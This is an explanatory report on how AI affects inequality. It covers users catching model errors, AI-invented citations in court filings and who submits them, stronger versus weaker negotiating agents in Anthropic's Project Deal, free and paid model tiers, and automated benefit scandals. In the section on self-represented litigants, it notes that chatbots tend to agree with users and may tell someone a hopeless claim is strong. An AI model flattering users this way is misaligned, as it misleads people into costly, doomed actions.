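This explanation came after the results, so it needs testing. The results may instead differ because the first three experiments gave people a fixed task, while the Kenyan owners decided for themselves what to ask and what to do with the answers, a difference Otis and colleagues emphasise. The two explanations overlap, because choosing among suggestions is hard mainly when the bad ones look as good as the rest. A direct test would show people with different levels of education the same answers, containing the same planted errors, and count how many errors each group caught.

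The evidence from programming is less clear. Code that fails to run is an obvious mistake, and less experienced developers gained more from an AI assistant in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. But Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Code can run and still be insecure or hard to maintain, and perhaps experienced developers are better at noticing that. The two studies also used different methods, so their results may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with errors.

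A trial in Sierra Leone shows that stronger users can gain more for other reasons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers in half of the classes used the Gemini tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others. The benefit was larger by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a pupil had started ahead, so it was about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one below.

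Undetected errors probably explain little of that difference, because the tutor mostly asked questions and seldom gave solutions, and a teacher was in the room. Google suspects that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker pupils back, and says that more accurate models alone will not fix this. People have to be able to read and understand an answer before they can notice a mistake in it.

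Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, offer a reason why AI might narrow gaps at first and widen them later. In their model, a worker improves a piece of work step by step and stops when they see nothing else to improve. If the worker spots another improvement with probability γ each time, and each improvement is worth M, the expected total is γM / (1 − γ). Someone who spots the next improvement half the time earns M on average, and someone who spots it nine times in ten earns 9M. If a tool raises M by $10, the first person gains $10 and the second gains $90.

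The tool also replaces the skill needed to make each improvement, which helps people who lacked that skill. Agrawal and colleagues think this equalising effect may dominate early on, and that differences in judgment matter more as tools improve. Noticing an error in a draft is one way of spotting an improvement, so people who are good at it would gain more from each new model.

The loan example shows why better models could also have the opposite effect. If the agent's failure rate fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the household with $6,000 should use it without a check. The agent would be worth $439 to that household, almost as much as the $472 it would be worth to the household with $100,000. A $100 check would save only $22 on average, so neither household would need an accountant. Access to checking matters most for tasks where failures are still fairly common, expensive and hard for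 a novice to see.

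## Whose AI mistakes reach the courts

Most AI mistakes leave no public record. Litigation is an exception, because judges explain their decisions in writing and often mention when a party has relied on something an AI tool made up. Court decisions therefore record individual errors that the people using the tools didn't catch, and they usually show whether those people had a lawyer.

The best-known error is the invented citation. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions in enough detail for anyone to look them up, but a language model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT made up. The judge attached one of them to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main legal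 research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then briefly added that fake case to their databases.

### Four chances to catch the error

The person who writes a document has the first chance to catch an invented citation, followed by any colleague who checks the draft, then the opponent, and finally the judge. People without a lawyer usually have no colleague to check their draft, and neither do many lawyers who practise alone.

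Anyone can check whether a case exists for free with a lookup tool from the non-profit Free Law Project, whose records contain more than 18 million citations. But people have to know to check. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) points out that people who don't know AI invents cases will sign this certification in good faith. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and so has an interest in the problem, but the argument is sound.

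Opponents have a strong reason to check court filings for mistakes, if they have the time and skill. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer noticed that six cases in the borrower's brief did not exist. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting errors and then cited more fake cases, 23 in all, and the borrower lost the appeal.

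Judges are the last check on AI errors, but they are busy. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, who wrote that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding such errors. At least one Indian judge has also cited invented cases.

Other errors are harder to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches four kinds of error with what would catch them:

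| Error | What catches it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A citation lookup | Free |
| A real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | Time and some legal knowledge |
| A real case that a court has since overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Usually a paid subscription |
| An argument that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Legal fees |

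The costs in the last column rise with the difficulty of the error, so money matters least for the easiest mistakes, which are also the kind that courts have recorded most often.

### Who appears in the database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. He includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334 cases worldwide as of 23 November 2026.

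Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University used the database to find out which US lawyers were making these mistakes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. They involved 129 law firms or government offices:

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 1,000 lawyers | 9 | 7.0% |
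| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, but a few wrong guesses would not change the pattern. A more serious problem is that most law firms are small. If firms with 25 lawyers or fewer made 90 percent of all filings, their share of these cases would not be unusual. Two cases from firms with over 1,000 lawyers seems low, since large firms file a lot of documents, but Pfefferkorn had no count of filings to compare it with.

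A firm's size is also only a rough guide to its clients' wealth. Morgan & Morgan, one of the two largest firms in the data, mainly represents people with injury claims. In 56 percent of the cases, the lawyer who made the error represented the plaintiff.

In the same download, people without a lawyer were responsible for another 160 US cases, about 58 percent of the two groups combined. A year later, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 US entries for self-represented people and 587 for lawyers, which put the self-represented share at about 60 percent. The number of cases had grown more than fivefold, but the split had hardly changed. Warnings and well-publicised fines therefore do not seem to have reduced lawyers' errors any faster than other people's.

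Other countries show a similar pattern. Macintosh Zheng found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that flagged non-existent cases, and self-represented people had submitted them in 87, or 78 percent. In 29 of the 111, the court did not establish that AI was the source. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 percent of 100 confirmed or suspected British cases to self-represented people and 18 percent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

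Courts usually treat self-represented people leniently. Of the 30 entries for self-represented people in Charlotin's database from 14 to 26 January 2026, half record a warning and seven record no penalty. Only two people had to pay money, and one of those payments was a $500 fine. In a Florida case, the judge advised against any penalty partly because the plaintiff had no lawyer and had tried to correct the error.

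Lawyers face heavier penalties. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries for lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. In 116 entries, the lawyer also received a professional sanction.

For people without a lawyer, the main harm from an AI mistake is often losing the case. One judge in January recommended permanently dismissing a Texas plaintiff's claim, and others refused to consider arguments that relied on invented material. Some of these claims would have failed anyway, so the database can't show how much difference the AI errors made.

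### More people are suing without a lawyer

The number of people suing without a lawyer in US federal courts has risen sharply since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Two 2026 studies measured this rise using court records, excluding lawsuits by prisoners.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million cases. For nearly two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11 percent of cases. That share rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same.

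In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson examined about 2.8 million cases and found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year it was 22.3 percent. The share began to climb by about three percentage points a year after the release, with no clear initial jump, as one would expect if people were gradually learning to use a new tool.

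Both studies also looked for AI-written text in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and probably contained too few by people representing themselves, so it doesn't show how many of those people use AI.

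Cohen-Sasson looked only at complaints by self-represented people, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under federal statutes. He scored each complaint on how varied its sentence lengths and vocabulary were and how many words typical of AI it contained. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. This measure would miss people who used AI for research or rewrote its text, so actual use is probably higher.

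The complaints flagged as AI-written looked more professional but did worse. They contained 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the rest. The flagged group won 6.4 percent of the cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 percent for the others. This difference could easily be chance, because the flagged group had only 47 such cases.

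AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. Cohen-Sasson suggests that models are good at legal language but worse at setting out the facts a court needs. But easier drafting could also bring in weaker cases that nobody would have filed before. Chatbots may make this worse because they tend to agree with their users, so someone with a hopeless claim may be told it is strong. A lawyer who expected to lose would often refuse the case, correcting the mistake before anything was drafted.

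The Decoder describes the extreme example of Sauve, a man who lives in his car. He used ChatGPT and Claude to write a new complaint and added 50 other filings, including a summary of supposedly helpful precedents. The judge dismissed the case a second time and ordered staff to shred anything else Sauve sent. He said he planned to use AI to produce filings good enough for the Supreme Court.

Shah and Levy found little overall change in outcomes. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI became widespread and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. These results are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's, because a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher for about one in seven complaints than for the rest would raise the overall rate by only about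 one point.

Because more people were suing, these early settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of the plaintiffs who settled might otherwise have received nothing, which supports the argument that even a flawed tool can help people with no better alternative.

The poorest people do not seem to account for most of the growth. Filing a federal case costs $405, but people who can't afford it may apply for a waiver. Cohen-Sasson reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Applying those shares to the average number of filings per quarter gives a rough estimate for each group:

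| Self-represented plaintiffs | Filings per quarter before ChatGPT | Filings per quarter afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | about 1,760 | about 2,310 | 31% |
| Without a fee waiver | about 2,400 | about 4,120 | 72% |

Both groups filed more cases, but the increase was more than twice as large among those who paid the fee. Many of them may be able to afford $405 but not the thousands of dollars a lawyer would charge. If AI caused the increase, the poorest gained less from it than people with a little more money, at least in federal court. Neither study covers state courts, which hear over 90 percent of civil cases.

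### Did AI cause the increase?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy have not shown that AI is responsible. It points out that filings were already rising in 2021, when many households were falling deeper into debt, and that people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer either. It also notes that federal agencies cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

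The reply is right that neither study proves causation. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. Shah and Levy acknowledge this and claim only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part.

Two trends weaken the case for debt as an explanation. People who fall behind on their bills usually become defendants, but the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Growing hardship should also have raised the share of plaintiffs with fee waivers, but that share fell. The cuts in enforcement are harder to rule out as a reason for the large rise in 2025, but they can't explain the rise in the self-represented share from 11.4 to 14.5 percent the year before.

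Georgetown Law also doubts the AI detector, Pangram, because such tools can wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers and because the test of Pangram that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal documents. Shah and Levy largely answer the second point with their own check, in which Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has measured by how much.

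### Do wealthier parties catch more of their errors?

According to the argument about unequal error correction, people with money will catch invented citations before filing. The database is consistent with this, but also with other explanations. All the numbers in the table below are invented. The first row describes self-represented people, and the other three describe large firms under different assumptions.

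| Group | Drafts with an invented citation | Errors the author or firm catches | Errors in filed documents | Errors the opponent or judge notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented people | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Large firms that check better | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Large firms that rely on AI less | 25 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Large firms whose errors attract less notice | 100 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

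The database records only the last column, so it would look the same in all three cases. Only the first of the three explanations for large firms supports the argument.

Some evidence suggests that large firms avoid AI mistakes by checking the output better. They are unlikely to have avoided them just by buying better software. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools invented or misstated material in 17 to 33 percent of answers. Vaquill found that 117 of the US entries for lawyers named the tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. Pfefferkorn compares lawyers with one another, and all of them have legal training and a duty to check their citations. If solo lawyers do make more of these errors per filing, lack of time and staff is a likely reason.

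But errors by wealthier parties may also be less likely to be noticed. A bank's lawyers will probably check a borrower's citations, while a borrower without a lawyer may not know how to check the bank's. Georgetown Law notes that debt collectors win many cases by default, meaning nobody appears on the other side to notice a mistake. Judges also screen self-represented people's complaints with particular care, so they may find more of the errors in them.

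A rough comparison suggests that, per case, self-represented people appear in the database about seven times as often as lawyers do. They account for about 60 percent of the relevant US entries but were involved in only about 17 percent of federal civil cases in 2025. This comparison overstates the gap, because about a third of the US entries come from state courts, where many more people represent themselves. It also doesn't measure error rates, because nobody knows how many filings in either group used AI. Lee gives the same warning about the British figures.

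Researchers could measure error rates by checking every citation in a random sample of filings and comparing parties with and without lawyers. This would reveal errors that opponents and judges had missed. If one group had fewer errors, it might have checked its filings better or used AI less. To tell which, researchers would need to know who had used AI and what the first drafts contained, and only the firms and litigants could provide that information.

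Invented citations may already be getting less common. Robert reports that new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models for the decline and thinks there are few such cases, all things considered.

Better models still make other mistakes. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court as saying that it now often sees false quotations and misstatements of law instead of fake cases. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A free lookup would catch none of these errors. If they replace invented citations, catching AI mistakes in court will depend more on being able to pay for a citator or a lawyer,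 and fewer of them will appear in a public database.

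## When one person's AI agent is better than another's

Anyone can look up an invented citation, but a bad bargain is harder to spot because the price usually looks reasonable. As more people let AI agents buy and sell for them, some will lose money because the other side has a better agent.

Sharp and colleagues call this "agentic inequality" and divide it into three dimensions. *Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all. For example, Anthropic says people on Claude's free plan can chat but can't hand off or schedule tasks. *Quality* covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, what other systems it can use and how it tends to behave. A tenant's agent that can search a database of local rents will probably bargain better than one that has to guess. *Quantity* is how many agents a person can run. Someone with 20 agents could contact every landlord in a city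 while someone with one is still working through the first few. Quantity can partly make up for quality, because several limited agents may outperform a stronger one if they differ enough, though extra copies of the same agent add less.

Sharp and colleagues also think agents could narrow existing gaps if good ones were widely available. Agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers, fill in forms and claim benefits for people who struggle with the paperwork. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make a similar argument about bargaining. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade, while the professionals they deal with handle sales every day. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give an occasional buyer the bargaining power of a frequent one.

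These arguments compare having an agent with having none. A tenant with a free agent may do better than one who negotiates alone, but worse than one whose agent is as good as the landlord's. Most experiments so far compare only weaker agents with stronger ones.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

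Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this until they had completed a survey. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

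The table shows how much difference the stronger model made.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that an item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

The price differences are about 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was $20.05. They are at least a fifth of the $12 median price, but the average is the fairer comparison because the differences are average effects. Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

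The result for the number of deals is the most reliable. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The participants were also a small group of volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which sells both models. They were trading with colleagues, whereas a company trying to maximise its profit might exploit a weak agent more.

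Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference in Project Deal. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. In contrast, *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the results of agents' negotiations depended heavily on who had written their instructions. People differed in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what they want. A skilled user might therefore make up for some of a weaker model's disadvantage, though Project Deal offers little support for that.

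### Losses that nobody notices

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People with Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices but did not rate their deals as less fair.

The survey also asked people to rank the four markets by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Any preference was therefore too weak to detect in such a small group, which doesn't show that people were unable to tell the difference. They may also have cared less about a few dollars than about what they ended up with, since one agent, for example, bought its owner a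 snowboard identical to one the owner already had.

These participants could compare the results of all four markets before ranking them. In an ordinary market, the bike's owner would see only the $38, a believable price for a broken bike.

When nobody notices a loss, the owner has no reason to complain, ask for a refund or switch to another agent, so the same loss can happen with the next sale. The chance of catching an error, d in the earlier formula for the value of an AI tool, is then close to zero, and the owner bears the whole loss.

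Money also protects people less after a bad deal than after other AI mistakes. A paid accountant can spot a wrong tax rule but can't easily tell what a better agent would have got for a bike. Savings make the loss easier to bear and perhaps harder to notice. The main protection is having a good agent from the start, so model tier may matter more in bargaining than in tasks where someone can check the answer.

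People would need to see what different agents achieve in the same negotiation to discover such losses. Sharp and colleagues propose standard tests that compare free and premium agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect that it will be hard to explain to consumers when an agent is likely to fail.

### Does the stronger agent always win?

In simulated negotiations, stronger agents usually get better deals, but the size of their advantage varies a lot. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more, while sellers with weaker models earned 7 to 14 percent less. Sellers may have had more to lose because only they knew the wholesale cost. Households mostly buy, which would limit their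 losses, but they sometimes sell valuable things, such as a home or a car.

Weaker agents also overspent more often. A small Qwen model exceeded the buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for the strongest models. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on buyers with little money. But agents with generous budgets bargained less and won smaller discounts. The difference in discounts is partly because a buyer who can't afford the full price can only complete a deal at a discount.

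The models that Zhu and colleagues tested are all old now. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had newer models negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 percent, and the top tier in none. This suggests that a mid-priced agent could prevent most of the worst deals.

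The strongest models did not always get the largest share of the gains. Alibaba's top Qwen model kept only 27 percent when selling to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini got 67 percent as a buyer. Instructions about how patient to be explained most of the variation in how agents split the gains. Someone who pays for an expensive agent could still do badly by choosing the wrong company or giving the wrong instructions.

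Other experiments have found more exceptions. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a very small model, GPT-4.1-nano, often captured the entire available gain when selling a house. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that large GPT agents improved their offers in one-cent steps and ran out of time. They averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, while an efficient market would have produced six.

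People without any agent could lose out too, if sellers raise prices to make up for what they lose to other people's agents. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car rental market where AI models played the customers, their assistants and the rental companies. Contracts included an optional extra that customers paid for unless they cancelled it online, which an assistant could do for them. Assistants saved customers about $13 a day at first, and $8.70 a day after the companies adjusted their prices.

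A simpler model with no AI had predicted that customers without an assistant would pay $3.60 a day more. In the AI simulation they paid only about 40 cents more, and the true effect could be zero. The companies raised their daily rates but cut their fees for everyone. But the simulated customers read the terms on 83 percent of days, and at most about 1 percent of real shoppers open such terms, so real customers without an assistant may be easier to exploit.

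### What free and paying users get

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their strongest models for people who pay. The table shows the main differences in late 2026.

| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | Sonnet and Haiku |
| $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol, with limited use of GPT-6 Astra for coding and longer tasks | Adds Opus, and Fable for an extra charge based on use |
| $100 | Adds GPT-6 Astra in ordinary chats, up to 50 messages a week | Adds Fable for up to half the weekly allowance |

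OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says free users can send unlimited everyday text messages but may see ads in some countries. They get Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). The details for paying ChatGPT users come from August and September reports by Deccan Chronicle and Notebookcheck, and may have changed since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains who can use Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available line of models.

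Most people use free versions of AI tools. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that more than 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or about 6 percent, were paying subscribers.

People who pay more can also use AI more. Claude's $100 plan has five times the weekly allowance of its $20 plan, and the next plan up has ten times. Developers who connect their own software to GPT-6 Astra start with a limit of 500 requests a minute, which rises to at least 10,000 as they spend more, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

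Some models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to security teams and life sciences researchers who pass its checks. An earlier version, Mythos 5, was the same model as the public Fable 5 with some safeguards removed (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). In one science test of the 5.2 versions, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent. OpenAI also requires approval for its advanced cybersecurity tools and offers a model called GPT-5.5 Rosalind Discovery only to some large customers. These restrictions matter for research and security, but access to the restricted models probably wouldn't give anyone much advantage in negotiating rent.

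Good comparisons of error rates between free and paid models are scarce. The test results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* leave out Sonnet and Haiku, the models that free users get, but they do show what the most expensive models add. On a test based on freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and Opus 5.5 21.3 percent. On a test of office work, the scores were much closer, at 66.1 and 61.2 percent, and Opus was slightly ahead under a second scoring method. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday work. For ordinary household tasks, the step from $20 to $100 may therefore matter less than the step from free to $20.

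Whether an upgrade is worthwhile also depends on how much a household spends. Suppose a $20-a-month plan gets prices 2 percent lower than a free one, which is close to the largest loss that Zhu and colleagues found for buyers. At $240 a year, the plan pays for itself only if the household spends more than $12,000 a year through its agent. If prices are 12 percent lower, roughly the difference in Project Deal, the threshold is $2,000. Richer households are more likely to reach either threshold. A poorer household may be right to stay with the free agent even though it gets worse deals.

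### Do falling prices close the gap?

These differences may matter less over time, mainly because good models quickly become cheaper. Opus 5.5, which comes with Claude's $20 plan, beat the earlier top model Fable 5.1 on 11 of the 12 scores Anthropic lists for both. Today's free models may also match some of the models people paid for last year.

But the best model can improve just as quickly. OpenAI gave free users access to GPT-5, its flagship at the time, when it launched the model in August 2025, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. Free users now get Luna, the smallest model of an older family, while the flagship is for paying customers. Luna may well be better than GPT-5 was, but free users are further behind the best available model than they were then.

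The price of the best model has not fallen steadily either. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it cost developers twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The later Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5, but still 60 percent more than Opus 4.8.

Falling prices help most with tasks that have a right answer. Once a free model can fill in a simple tax return correctly, a better model adds little. In a negotiation, the result also depends on the other side's agent, so a free agent can improve every year and still lose to a better one. But the loss may be small. When Liang and Xu replaced a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the gains fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent.

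*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals for making negotiations more equal. One is to guarantee everyone a basic agent. The other is to certify agents' abilities so that people can choose to deal only with agents about as capable as their own. The second would be hard to use where it matters most, because a tenant who needs somewhere to live can't easily turn down a landlord for having a better agent.

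## Automated decisions about people, and who contests them

Unlike a chatbot's advice, an automated decision by a benefits office, insurer or bank takes effect at once, and anyone who thinks it is wrong has to contest it.

### The steps of contesting a decision

Contesting a decision usually takes five steps:

1. **Learning about it.** The person has to see the decision and, ideally, know that software was involved. People who move often may never get the letter.
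2. **Getting reasons.** A phrase such as "income discrepancy" doesn't show which figure is wrong. Finding out may take hours on the phone, which costs an hourly worker wages.
3. **Gathering evidence.** This may mean old payslips, bank statements or a doctor's letter. A former employer may have closed.
4. **Meeting the deadline.** US health insurers must allow 180 days for an appeal, but people accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan had 30.
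5. **Living without the money.** If a benefit of $300 a week stops for ten weeks, the household has to find $3,000 elsewhere, often by borrowing or falling behind on rent.

Someone who fails at any step loses, so the chances multiply. The table uses invented numbers for two households with equally good cases.

| Step | Richer household | Poorer household |
|---|---|---|
| Learns about the decision | 95% | 60% |
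| Gets usable reasons | 90% | 70% |
| Assembles a good appeal | 80% | 40% |
| Meets the deadline | 95% | 70% |
| Can wait for the result | 95% | 60% |
| Completes all five | 62% | 7% |

The poorer household has a better than even chance at four of the five steps, but it completes all five only one time in 14. Moderate disadvantages at each step can therefore produce a very large difference in who contests decisions.

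### Who recognises AI when they meet it

A person can appeal a decision without knowing that software was involved, but knowing helps. For example, someone who knows that a computer compared two databases can ask which entries didn't match.

In *Socioeconomic Disparities in AI Awareness* (*Information, Communication & Society*, 2026), Wang, Zhou and Liu tested whether this knowledge follows income and education, using a Pew survey that asked 10,087 US adults to identify AI in everyday applications. People with higher incomes or more education were more aware of AI, felt more familiar with it and used it more. *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, a summary by the publisher, Taylor & Francis, says education was more closely linked to AI use than income was. Feeling familiar with AI predicted awareness better than using it did, perhaps because people often use AI without realising it. In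 Wang's example, job applicants who know that employers screen applications with AI tailor their CVs accordingly, while others miss out without knowing why.

The summary doesn't give the size of these differences, and Ford and Ford question the method. The survey's measure of AI use had no option for people who never used AI, and the analysis treated income brackets as if they were evenly spaced numbers. Ford and Ford think the direction of the results may still be right.

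The data also date from 2022, and awareness has grown since. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025. *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.* (Price, 2025) describes a more recent quiz that suggests a modest income gap, with 27 percent of people earning over $100,000 scoring high on knowledge of AI, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $25,000. Even in the richer group, almost three-quarters did not score high, so lack of awareness is a problem for most people and only somewhat worse for the poor.

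### Three benefit scandals

Three governments using automated systems have wrongly accused large numbers of people of claiming too much in benefits. The software was much simpler than today's AI, but the cases show how long automated errors can last when the people affected have little money.

| System | Wrongly affected | Began | Government stopped or changed the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment fraud | About 44,000 fraud findings | October 2013 | September 2015 |
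| Australia's Robodebt | About 433,000 people | 2015 | November 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | More than 40,000 parents | Mid-2000s, with risk scoring from 2013 | October 2019 |

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS that searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers reported. It sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding work. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud by default. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from their wages and tax refunds.

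When the agency later reviewed its decisions, it found that 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Some people had won individual appeals, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The wider correction followed a 2015 lawsuit by claimants and the autoworkers' union, press reports, and pressure from federal officials and the state auditor. The agency did not finish its review until August 2017, almost four years after the system started.

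Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The average is A$500 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in all. The method goes wrong mainly for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

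The government expected people to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, but it kept using the method on everybody else. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn about them.

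The practice ended after Victoria Legal Aid took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court. She had learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. The court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis and collected about A$750 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

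The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Officials decided the cases. They read the law strictly and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros.

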